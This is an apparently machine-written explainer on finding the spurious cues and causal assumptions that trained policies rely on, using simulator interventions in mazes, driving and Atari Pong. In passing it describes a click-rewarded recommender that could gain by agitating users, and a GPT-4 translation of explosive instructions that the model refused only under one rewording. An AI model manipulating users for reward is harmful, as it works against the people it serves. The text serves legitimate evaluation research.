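# Finding the Causal Assumptions a Trained Policy Relies On Before It Is Deployed

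## What does it mean for a trained policy to rely on a causal assumption?

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In modern systems the rule is usually a neural network, which training adjusts until its actions match an expert's or earn a high reward. The network can come to rely on any regularity that helps in training. Some of these regularities reflect how the world works, but others are accidents of how the training data came about, and a policy that relies on those can fail badly when conditions change. Researchers in machine learning and causal inference have developed several ways to find out which kind a policy relies on before it is deployed.

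*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a standard example, in which a network learns to drive by copying recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes the windshield and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up when the driver brakes. The network can fit the recordings by braking when a pedestrian is in the road, or about as well by braking when the indicator is on, because the two nearly always occur together in the recordings. But a network that relies on the indicator never starts braking when it drives, because the indicator comes on only once the car is braking.

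The network that responds to the indicator light works only if the light comes on whenever the car should brake. This was true while a human operated the brake pedal. A *causal assumption* is a dependence between variables that must hold in the world for a policy to keep working. The network need not represent the assumption anywhere. Having a causal assumption is not a defect, since the network that responds to pedestrians also needs the brake pedal to slow the car. The problem is a *shortcut*, which is reliance on a variable that was correlated with success in training but does not cause it. Such a variable, here the indicator light, is called *spurious*.

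### The vocabulary of causal models

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable, giving each variable's value in terms of other variables and chance. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use a clinic with two treatments, X = 0 and X = 1. Let U be a patient's age, scaled to run evenly from 0 to 1, and let Y = 1 mean recovery. With one of their constants set to 0.1, the model is:

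- X = 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise X = 0
- Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1·X, otherwise Y = 0

The top line describes the physicians, who give treatment 0 only to the oldest fifth of patients. The bottom line describes the biology. Treatment 0 is better because it cures everyone younger than 0.4, while treatment 1 cures only those younger than 0.3. But the clinic's records make treatment 1 look better. Nobody on treatment 0 recovers, since all of them are too old for either treatment to work, while 37.5% of the patients on treatment 1 do (0.3 divided by 0.8).

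An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the equations, this means replacing the line for X with X = x and leaving the others unchanged. Under do(X = 0), 40% of patients recover, and under do(X = 1), 30% do, which ranks the two values of X correctly. An intervention can also show that the driving network relies on the dashboard indicator light. If we wire the light to a switch and turn it on when the road is clear, the network brakes, though a human driver would carry on.

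A *counterfactual* is what the outcome of a past case would have been if one thing had been different and everything else, including chance, had stayed the same. If a patient received treatment 1 and did not recover, that patient's U must lie between 0.3 and 0.8. Treatment 0 works only when U is below 0.4, which covers a fifth of that range, so the probability that it would have cured this patient is 0.2, compared with 0.4 for patients overall. Anyone with a copy of a network can run it on both versions of a case, which is impossible with a patient, so many tests of policies use a *counterfactual pair*, meaning two inputs or episodes that are identical except for one variable. For example, two images might show the same street and the same pedestrian, with the indicator on in one and off in the other.

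*Distribution shift* is a change, between training and use, in the process that generates situations. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and learns to treat blue sky as a sign that it is safe to accelerate. In overcast Seattle, the roads and the physics are the same, but the sky is grey. A shift can also come from the policy itself. In the braking example, nothing outside the car changes, but the network takes over from the human, and its own actions now determine when the light comes on.

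### Cues and levers

A variable can matter to a policy as a *cue* or as a *lever*. It is a cue if the policy reads it, so that changing it changes the action. It is a lever if the policy acts to change it because the policy assumes, in effect, that doing so will bring about a result.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines both ideas formally. A policy *responds* to X if some intervention do(X = x) changes its decision under some setting of the chance factors. For levers, the paper defines an *instrumental control incentive*. This incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, the expected payoff would change if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. On a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, such an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through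 X to the payoff.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It reads a model of the user's original opinions and picks posts to suit them, so those opinions are a cue. They cannot be a lever, because no post can change what the user thought beforehand. The opinions the user holds after reading can be a lever, because posts affect them and they affect clicks. The system may therefore gain by stirring up strong emotions if an agitated user clicks more predictably. An analyst who only varied the system's inputs would find the cue but could miss the lever.

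Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The system then gets no reward for changing the user's mind. The posts may still change the user's mind as a side effect. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) has a separate concept, the impact incentive, for variables that an agent affects, intentionally or not.

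These theorems concern optimal policies in an environment whose causal diagram is known. A trained network may be far from optimal, and it may act on a variable that has no effect on the outcome. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, mention the rooster that crows before sunrise. An agent within earshot can use the crowing to predict sunrise, but waking the rooster at midnight will not bring up the sun. An agent that always happened to wake it just before dawn would never learn that the crowing doesn't cause the sunrise.

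### Three targets of analysis

An analyst who asks what a policy relies on may want to know which variables change the network's action, what the agent in effect believes about the consequences of acting, or what is actually true of the environment. The agent's beliefs make up its *world model*, a representation of how the environment works that is either explicit or implied by the agent's choices. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish belief from fact in their notation, using a full structural causal model for the environment and a much sparser causal diagram for the agent, which usually doesn't see the full model.

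The answers can differ. In the driving network, the indicator changes the action, though it has no influence on whether anyone should brake. The network may have no beliefs about the indicator's effect, since training scored it only on matching the driver's actions and not on what followed from them. The recommender's choice of inflammatory posts, by contrast, could be evidence that it in effect treats anger as a route to clicks. Whether angry users really click more is a fact about users, so inspecting the recommender can't establish it.

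Altering the environment in a simulator, or comparing inputs that differ in one respect, mainly gives evidence about what changes the policy's action. Changing what an agent believes about its rewards, or inferring a causal model from its choices, gives evidence about what it takes the consequences of its actions to be. Interventions on a network's *activations*, the values it computes internally while processing an input, can give either kind of evidence, depending on what the analyst looks for. Learning what is true of the environment requires experimenting on it. For this purpose, Volodin and colleagues define the correct causal graph as the one with the smallest worst-case prediction error across data-gathering policies, so that no choice of actions could reveal it to be wrong.

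To call a cue a shortcut, we therefore have to show that the policy's action depends on the cue and that success at the task doesn't. A sensitivity test on the network can show only the first.

### Why a good training score cannot reveal a shortcut

Suppose two policies choose the same action on every observation that occurs in training, even though one responds to pedestrians and the other to a light. They produce the same episodes and earn the same return (the total reward over an episode), so no statistic computed from their training performance can distinguish them. Testing on held-out data from the same source does not help, because the pedestrians and the light coincide in that data too.

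More data of the same kind may not help either. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot-learning setup in which part of the network can reproduce a term of its training target exactly by copying its own input. This shortcut is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so extra demonstrations will not remove it. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that even a policy built on imperfect correlations may look optimal in training if most of the data contain them.

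da Costa Cunha and colleagues measured how large the hidden failure can be. They used CartPole, a standard exercise in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The real state has 4 features: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The experimenters added 8 spurious features that carried a signal correlated with the best action during training and turned into pure noise afterwards. This is a *planted shortcut*, one that researchers train into a policy on purpose so that they know the right answer. They trained one policy on all 12 features and another on the 4 real ones, using the same family of learning algorithm, and repeated the comparison with a pole twice as long and with one three times as heavy.

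| Pole | Features the policy receives | Return in training conditions | Return after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | all 12 | 416 | 15 |
| Standard | 4 real | 500 | 500 |
| Long | all 12 | 460 | 23 |
| Long | 4 real | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy | all 12 | 490 | 14 |
| Heavy | 4 real | 346 | 347 |

The policies with access to the shortcut lost 95% or more of their return. The heavy pole is the most instructive case because choosing a policy by training score would have selected the wrong one. The shortcut made that task easier, and the policy with access to it scored 490 in training, compared with 346 for the policy without it.

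The planted signal in this study was strong, so the results are little help in estimating how often ordinary training produces such a policy. The sound policy was sound only because the experimenters withheld the eight features they already knew to be spurious. This remedy works when the spurious features are known, but in practice they are difficult to identify.

### Shortcuts in agents that explore for themselves

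Policies trained by reinforcement learning can also rely on spurious correlations. An imitator only watches while it learns, whereas a reinforcement learning agent acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Its actions are interventions, which give it a chance to discover that the light does nothing. But Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Resolving Causal Confusion* that when exploration was insufficient, even algorithms with a formal guarantee of efficient learning relied on spurious correlations, and mild shifts could then cause catastrophic failure.

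Part of the explanation is that a settled policy creates correlations of its own. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding* and demonstrate it in a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, then must cross the maze to the goal of the same colour. The right goal gives a reward of +1, the wrong goal −1, and each step −0.1. The agent always sees its location, but at first it also has to remember the signal. After enough practice it takes one path on green and another on purple, so its location alone indicates the right goal and it can forget the signal without losing reward. An agent that reaches the green goal under its usual policy is certain to get +1, but one placed there by the intervention do(location = green goal) gets +1 or −1 depending on a signal it no longer tracks.

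To test for this, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which slides the agent from one path to the other. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from the current policy's own recent experience. Return on the icy maze rose early in training and then fell as the agents committed to their routes, so a half-trained agent coped better with the ice than the finished one. Nobody had built a coincidence into the icy maze, unlike the platform game CoinRun, where designers always placed the coin at the far end of the level during training.

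The habit can also lead an agent to ignore something it can observe. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other, where the agent observes both its location and whether it holds the key. Because the agent always starts beside the key during training, it learns to treat being far down the corridor as a sign that it has the key. If it then starts near the door without the key, it walks to the door anyway.

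Broader experience helps, though not reliably. DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, handled the icy maze well when the store held 100,000 steps but did worse when it held only the latest 10,000, nearly all from similar routes. Replacing a fifth of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in that maze, but similar noise was not enough in the key-and-door corridor. In the later paper, Suau finds that agents in three simple environments coped with unfamiliar paths when training scored each action by its *advantage* rather than its total expected return. The advantage is the amount by which an action's expected return exceeds the average for the situation as the network represents it. Using it shrinks the updates from situations the policy meets constantly and gives rare ones more weight. But PPO normally uses advantages, and it still failed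 in the 2023 experiments. Suau's own results also vary with batch size and with how the advantages are normalised, so this looks like a partial remedy.

All of these are toy environments, and Suau and colleagues leave open to what extent the effect occurs in realistic ones. They do cite earlier reports of agents that based their actions on a timer, their own posture or their previous sequence of moves.

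More random exploration may not stop a model from relying on a feature that fails in rarely visited states. Volodin and colleagues give a calculation for a model that learns to predict reward and can use either of two features. The first is informative everywhere but wrong with probability p. The second is perfect in the places an agent usually visits but useless in one distant state, which the agent reaches only by making the same choice about n times in a row. An agent acting at random reaches that state with a probability that shrinks like 1/2ⁿ. If that probability is much smaller than p, the model has less error on average when it uses the second feature. With n = 10 and p = 0.01, random exploration reaches the distant state on the order of once in a thousand episodes, too rarely to outweigh the first feature's 1% error everywhere else. Running ten times as many random episodes would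 not change these proportions, but using a policy that goes to the distant state on purpose would.

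## How do experiments in a simulator separate causes from coincidences?

When a pedestrian and a dashboard light always appear together in training, an analyst has to create situations that contain only one of them to find out which makes the policy brake. This is slow and dangerous on a real road but easy in a simulator, where the analyst can also replay the same moment and change only the light. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a paper from DeepMind, describes a procedure for such experiments and tries it on trained agents in six small grid worlds. The paper treats each agent as a black box and assumes that the analyst learns nothing from the people who trained it.

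### How the procedure works

The analyst begins by describing the agent and its environment as a single system. At each time step t, the environment is in some state w and gives the agent an observation o. The agent updates its memory m and takes an action a, which helps determine the environment's next state. Chance may enter at any of these points. But a computer program gets its random numbers from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the *seed*. Déletang and colleagues make the seed, ω, an explicit input, so that four functions describe the whole interaction:

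- wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)
- oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)
- mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)
- aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

These equations form a structural causal model. They are deterministic once the seed is fixed, so the same seed and starting state always give the same episode. The analyst can rewind an episode to any step, change one thing and let it continue. Changing the seed at the first step gives a new episode, while changing the state at the second step gives a branch that shares its beginning with the original and differs afterwards only because of the change. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes Interphyre, a physics simulator that does this by saving and restoring snapshots. Its two branches are bit-for-bit identical until the change.

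Next, the analyst picks a few variables that describe the behaviour at a useful level, such as which side the reward is on and which way the agent turns, and draws arrows between them to express a hypothesis about what affects what. The analyst then estimates the probabilities from simulated episodes, called *rollouts*. Déletang and colleagues start with a flat prior, which treats every possible value of a probability as equally likely, and update it with the counts from the rollouts. If a variable has two outcomes and one occurs k times in n rollouts, its estimated probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2). An outcome that occurs in all of 250 rollouts therefore gets 251/252, or 0.996, so the many 0.996s in their results may well be for outcomes that occurred in every rollout.

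Some interventions force a transition that the system would never make by itself, such as a lava tile appearing beside the agent. Existing rollouts don't show what happens next, so the analyst has to run new ones from the altered state. After estimating the probabilities, the analyst can use the model to work out which variables are associated, what would happen under an intervention, or what would have happened in a particular past episode. Déletang and colleagues advise also checking these answers in the simulator.

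### The grass-and-sand maze

The paper's simplest experiment uses a T-shaped maze. The agent walks up the stem and turns left or right, and one end holds a reward pill. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor indicated the pill's position, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and position. In the results, grass goes with a pill on the left and sand with a pill on the right, but the paper's description of the set-up reverses this.

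The experimenters chose one of the two matched mazes at random and then decided at random whether to move the pill to the other end. In another version, they changed the floor at random. The estimates come from 1,000 rollouts.

| Probability that the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| left, when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill happens to be on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
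| left, under do(pill = left) | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, under do(pill = right) | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| left, under do(floor = grass) | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| right, under do(floor = sand) | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Without any intervention, both agents reach the pill about 99% of the time. When the experimenters set the pill's position independently of the floor, agent A reaches it only about half the time.

A policy driven entirely by the floor has to land near one half, and a short calculation shows why. The probability of going left under the intervention is an average over the two floors:

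P(left | do(pill = left)) = P(left | grass, pill left) · P(grass) + P(left | sand, pill left) · P(sand)

In the matched mazes, a pill on the left always comes with grass, so the second term, for sand, has zero weight. The intervention gives it weight again. If agent A responds only to the floor, the pill's position doesn't change either term. The agent goes left with probability 0.996 on grass and 1 − 0.987 = 0.013 on sand. With equal numbers of grass and sand floors, the average is 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.013, or about 0.50, whether the pill is on the left or the right.

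The measured values, 0.536 and 0.473, differ slightly from 0.5, but they fit the explanation closely. Agent A goes left 53.6% of the time when the pill is on the left and 52.7% of the time (1 − 0.473) when it is on the right, so moving the pill changes how often it goes left by less than one percentage point. A sample with about 53% grass floors would produce roughly both figures.

The value of one half depends on the mix of floors. If nine floors in ten were grass, a policy that followed the floor would go left about 90% of the time under do(pill = left) and would look fairly sound. But it would also go left about 90% of the time under do(pill = right), which would show that it wasn't following the pill. The difference an intervention makes is therefore a more reliable measure. Moving the pill from right to left raises the probability of going left by 0.009 for agent A and by 0.992 for agent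 B. Changing the floor from sand to grass raises it by 0.983 for agent A and by 0.012 for agent B.

Agent A's overall success rate near 50% means that it went to the wrong end in almost every mismatched maze, as it would if it were following the floor. If the unfamiliar mazes had merely disoriented it, it would have turned at random in the mismatched mazes while still succeeding in the matched ones, for an overall success rate near 75%.

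Moving the pill would have shown that agent A wasn't following it, even if nobody had suspected the floor. An analyst can always vary the thing that ought to matter and check whether the policy follows it. Finding out what the policy follows instead requires another hypothesis, and Déletang and colleagues warn that this can be much harder when the answer isn't easy to see.

Reliance on a coincidence can also be partial. In another of their experiments, an agent was trained to collect a reward that was always in the southern quadrant of a square room. When the experimenters moved the reward, the agent collected it 98.6% of the time in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. A second agent, trained with rewards all over the room, succeeded at least 98.5% of the time in every quadrant. In tests that kept the reward in the south, the two agents had similar success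 rates, 96.5% and 98.8%. Testing across the whole room could still mislead if only the average were reported, because the first agent's average over the quadrants is 61%, far above its result in the north.

### Changing something partway through an episode

Some shortcuts arise only when the agent acts. Suau and colleagues' maze agents, for example, used their location in place of a signal they had seen at the start. Déletang and colleagues tested for this in a maze where a tile at the start shows which end holds the reward (grass for left, sand for right) and the agent can see only one tile around itself. One of their agents had internal memory, and the other, which had none, still reached the correct end 99.0% of the time after grass and 97.7% after sand. Both agents drifted early towards the side where the reward would be, so their routes looked alike.

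To tell them apart, the experimenters let each agent take three steps and then pushed it against the opposite wall of the corridor. The agent with a memory crossed back and reached the correct end in 99.6% of runs after either cue. The agent without one reached it in 10.7% of runs after grass and 0.4% after sand. An agent that had lost track would have been right about half the time, but this one usually went to the wrong end, which shows that it was using the nearest wall to decide where to turn. No change to the starting conditions would have had the same effect, because the agent puts itself against the wall after seeing the cue.

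When an experiment changes a step partway through an episode, the result can depend on whether the later steps reuse the original random numbers. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates this with a chain of four steps, each with value 0 or 1. Steps 0, 1 and 2 are coin flips, and of these, only step 1 affects the outcome. Step 3 copies step 1 with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3.

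In an example run, steps 1 and 3 both came out as 1, so the outcome was 1. If the analyst redraws step 0 and every later step, the average outcome falls to 0.5, even though step 0 has no effect, because steps 1 and 3 were also redrawn. Redrawing step 1 and every later step produces the same fall. If the analyst instead keeps the original random numbers for the later steps, redrawing step 0 doesn't change the outcome, but redrawing step 1 still lowers the average by 0.5.

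Even then, a zero doesn't prove that a step had no effect on the outcome. In about one run in ten, step 3 reverses step 1. If step 1 was 1 and step 3 was 0, the outcome was 0.5. Setting step 1 to 0 with the same random numbers changes step 3 to 1, and the outcome is 0.5 again. Step 1 affects the outcome by two routes, which cancel. In Mahale's example they cancel exactly only when both routes carry equal weight, but the analyst can't detect this from a single replay. Redrawing is also useless at a step where the policy always makes the same choice, so the analyst has to force a different action there.

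The same approach works for language-model agents, though less cleanly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats an agent's run as a structural causal model and offers five interventions: resampling an action, forcing a specific one, replacing a tool call's result, editing the history, or swapping the model from some point onward. The software then runs the agent forward many times and compares the outcomes.

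However, exact replay is often impossible. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language-model services can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word or word fragment. Shah therefore measures how often a replayed action matches the recorded one, and finds that a model running locally, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, replays exactly. The demonstrations also use imitation tools, because rewinding an episode would not undo a real refund or email.

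### Two causal stories that fit the same observations

In the maze, more varied observations would eventually have revealed the shortcut, but in other cases no amount of observation helps. Déletang and colleagues put a blue and a red agent in a corridor, where both step left or right at the same moment. The leader chooses its direction at random, and the other agent copies that choice except for occasional random moves. The analyst has to work out which agent is the leader.

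The published results imply that the two agents matched about 89% of the time. The probability that both go left is 0.5 × 0.89, or 0.445, whether blue or red leads. Every other combination of moves also has the same probability under both hypotheses, because P(blue) · P(red | blue) and P(red) · P(blue | red) are two ways of writing one joint distribution. An analyst who starts out undecided will therefore still be at 50% after a million observations.

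Pushing the red agent to the left breaks the tie. If red leads, blue should follow it left with probability 0.89. If blue leads, it takes no notice of the push and goes left half the time. Suppose that blue goes right. The probability that blue is the leader becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.11), or about 0.82. If blue goes left, it becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.89), or about 0.36. (Déletang and colleagues report 0.823 and 0.361.)

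A single push is only moderate evidence, especially when blue follows red, because blue would have gone the same way half the time even if it were the leader. But repeating the push strengthens the evidence, unlike repeating the observation. If blue followed red on five separate pushes, the probability that red leads would be about 95%.

### Testing levers

The pill and floor experiments concern cues that a policy reads, while Déletang and colleagues' last experiment concerns a lever, meaning something a policy acts to change. An agent starts in a room with a key and a door. The reward is behind the door, which is open in some episodes and shut in others. One agent, which I'll call the selective agent, trained on both kinds of episode and seems to fetch the key only when it needs it. The other trained only with the door shut and always fetches the key.

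Both agents collect the reward about 98% or 99% of the time. The key helps the selective agent, but observation alone makes it look useless. The agent gets the reward in 97.4% of the episodes where it takes the key and in 98.9% of those where it doesn't. When the experimenters decide whether it has the key, it succeeds 97.9% of the time with the key and 49.7% without. The first comparison hid this difference because the agent skips the key only when the door is open and the key isn't needed.

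The state of the door separates the two agents:

| | Selective agent | Agent that always fetches the key |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the key under do(door = shut) | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Takes the key under do(door = open) | 0.513 | 0.996 |
| Reward under do(takes key) | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Reward under do(no key) | 0.497 | 0.334 |

Even the selective agent takes the key in about half of the episodes with an open door, so "fetches the key only when the door is shut" overstates how selective it is. The paper doesn't explain this behavior, but perhaps the key sometimes lies on the agent's path.

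Déletang and colleagues measure how strongly the door influences the reward through the key. They combine the door's effect on the key with the key's effect on the reward. For the selective agent, this gives 0.998 × 0.979 + 0.002 × 0.497 = 0.978 with the door shut and 0.513 × 0.979 + 0.487 × 0.497 = 0.744 with it open. The difference, 0.234, is the strength of the pathway. For the agent that always fetches the key, the difference is 0.001. The selective agent gets the reward 99.5% of the time when the door is open, so the 0.744 is useful only for the comparison and not as a success rate.

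Opening the door in advance gives the agent the outcome it needed the key for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds a general test from this idea. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car as well. He would leave the garage alone if the payout were certain anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. The payout is therefore his reason, and the car's destruction is a side effect.

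By this test, the selective agent fetches the key at least partly to get through the door. The other agent still fetches the key when the door is already open, so its fetching can't depend on opening the door. Its training included no open doors and nothing that taught it to leave the key behind.

The test can miss a real reason for acting or suggest a false one. An agent with several reasons may carry on when the analyst guarantees only one of the outcomes it wants. The formal definition deals with this by searching over sets of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues concede is infeasible in practice. The intervention may also change more than the analyst intended. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. It did so, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the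 refusal would mean that GPT-4 had been translating in order to teach the user to make explosives, but Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the extra sentence named them, or that the sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

A more direct way to test whether a policy relies on an action's effect is to change that effect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it aims for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other side. Aiming right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 =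 0.70, and aiming left gets it with probability 0.30.

If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that knows this will aim left. That shows only that it responds to where the cheese is. In a second test, the cheese is back on the right 90% of the time, but the ice is changed so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. Aiming right then gets the cheese with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so a mouse that has learned about the ice will aim left. A mouse that had only learned to head for the cheese would respond to the first change but not to the second. Kenton and colleagues add a further check. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

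A thermostat fails such a test. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat keeps it on. The thermostat works only as long as its "on" signal warms the room, and it can't detect when this stops being true.

Kenton and colleagues use nearly the same example and point out that the thermostat's designers would have made it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. So the thermostat adapts only when considered together with its design process. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The network's weights are frozen after training, and it will not in general respond to a change in what its actions do. Developers would get a different policy if they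 trained it again in the altered environment.

An analyst who rewires the environment and then retrains the policy learns whether a dependence shapes what training produces. To learn what a finished policy assumes, the analyst must rewire the environment and leave the policy unchanged. If the policy keeps acting as before and the results turn bad, it was relying on the old effect, as the thermostat was. If it changes its behaviour appropriately, it must have observed something that revealed the change, and its training must have prepared it to respond. An unchanged action alone is weak evidence about the policy's goal, because a frozen policy can't respond to a change it can't detect.

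Retraining also matters for Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward a post recommender for the clicks that a separate user model predicts. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if posts changed people's opinions in a different way. If the user model had been fitted to past clicks, as is common, different clicks would have led to different predictions, and training would have produced a different policy. The recommender could then still favour posts that get clicks by changing opinions, because the user model would have learned that such posts get clicks. Kenton and colleagues think that Everitt and colleagues probably had another way of making the predictions in mind, but the original diagram doesn't show which. This argument is a thought experiment, and Kenton and colleagues didn't retrain a recommender to check it.

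### What the method requires

All of these experiments start from a list of candidate variables that the analyst has to supply. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that one knows how to measure and set, and whose values don't rule each other out by definition. If the model leaves out an agent's actual goal, their algorithm will label the nearest cause of that goal as the goal instead. Déletang and colleagues call the work labour-intensive and don't see how to automate it. Their models also lack confidence intervals, so an analyst could underestimate the chance of a rare failure.

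The other requirement is a simulator that the analyst can reset. Without one, the analyst can sometimes rely on what is known about similar agents. Déletang and colleagues imagine seeing an unknown agent once, as it picks up a red pill in the only room that is open. They ask what it would have done if the other room, which also holds a red and a green pill, had been open instead. Having trained one agent to prefer red and another to prefer green, they conclude from the single observation that the unknown agent prefers red with probability 0.996. An agent that prefers red takes the red pill with probability 0.996, so the probability that the unknown agent would have taken the red pill in the other room is about 0.996 × 0.996, or 0.992. This estimate assumes that the unknown agent is one of those two types, so it does not cover an agent that always takes the nearest pill.

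Finally, the simulator has to match the deployment environment in the respects that matter to the policy. *CAMO* (2026) uses paired runs with shared seeds to work out causes in simulated groups of language-model agents, and it presents its findings as evidence about that simulator only. This limitation is serious for robots, which have to act in the physical world, but it doesn't affect the toy mazes, where the simulator is the entire environment.

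*SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares robot-arm policies in simulation and on real hardware in matching episodes. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points, and paired episodes had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the policy. One policy put an object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes but only 3 of 9 real ones. Real-world success rates on the bin tasks were low mainly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and so easier to knock out of place. The policies relied on the bin staying put, which it did in every simulated episode, so no experiment that varied only the objects or the camera view could have revealed the assumption. An analyst would have had to think of varying the bin's weight.

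A simulator can also be too hard. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy that stacked dishes successfully in every real trial did so in only 34% of simulated ones, and another succeeded in 40% of real trials but no simulated ones. The simulator still ranked the policies similarly to real trials, and real and simulated success rates on that task had a correlation of 0.88. A causal test can still work when simulated success rates are wrong overall, if a change that hurts the policy in simulation also hurts it in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore judges simulators partly by whether they reproduce a policy's pattern of failures under changes to the visual scene, the layout, the instructions and the required behaviour. But a policy that already scores zero in simulation can't do any worse, so the experiment would find no harmful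 change whether or not the policy relied on a shortcut.

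## What have altered environments revealed about game, driving and robot policies?

In the video game Pong, two players each slide a paddle up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. A game ends when one player reaches 21 points, so the margin runs from −21 to 21. Networks trained by reinforcement learning often beat the built-in opponent by nearly 20 points. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that a policy can win by this much by watching the opponent's paddle, although such a large margin suggests that it has learned to watch the ball.

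The researchers had built an agent whose decisions people can read. It lists the objects on the screen, computes relations between them such as distances, and chooses a move with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about those numbers. In the Pong position they examined, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle towards the ball's height with a short delay, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

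To test whether ordinary networks also relied on the opponent's paddle, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores fell to the level of random play for both the readable agent and the networks. But the networks had not been trained on screens with only one paddle, so their scores could have dropped because the image was unfamiliar.

### Freezing the opponent in Pong

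*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a collection of altered Atari games, includes a less conspicuous change. The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers overwrite values in the console's memory while a game is running. In their altered Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. Every object looks the same as usual, and the only difference is that the opponent's height no longer indicates the ball's height while the agent is getting into position.

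Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran six kinds of trained agent on both versions without further training. Four of them (DQN, M-DQN, i-DQN and C51) learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly.

| Player | Normal Pong | Opponent frozen |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
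| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People without expert training | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random moves | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA hardly changed, and the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap (7 to 11 and 1 to 10), so an agent can play Pong well without this shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and updating the policy may explain this, but its network also has a different design, and they didn't test these explanations separately. The input matters too, since two PPO agents that saw the game with the background masked out still won by 12 points against the frozen opponent.

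The human scores are meant to show that the altered game is no harder. Participants practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. The final analysis covered 128 people and 15 games with one alteration each. Average scores rose with the alteration in 13 games and fell in two. The comparison is weak for Pong, because people were already losing the normal game so badly that they could hardly do worse. Participants also always played the altered version last, when they had the most practice. The sample instruction page for the road-crossing game Freeway states that all the cars are stopped, which the networks had no way to learn in advance.

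Training a new agent on the altered game gives a better control, because if that agent does well, the game can't be too hard for the algorithm. In the *HackAtari* experiments, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO from scratch on the altered games.

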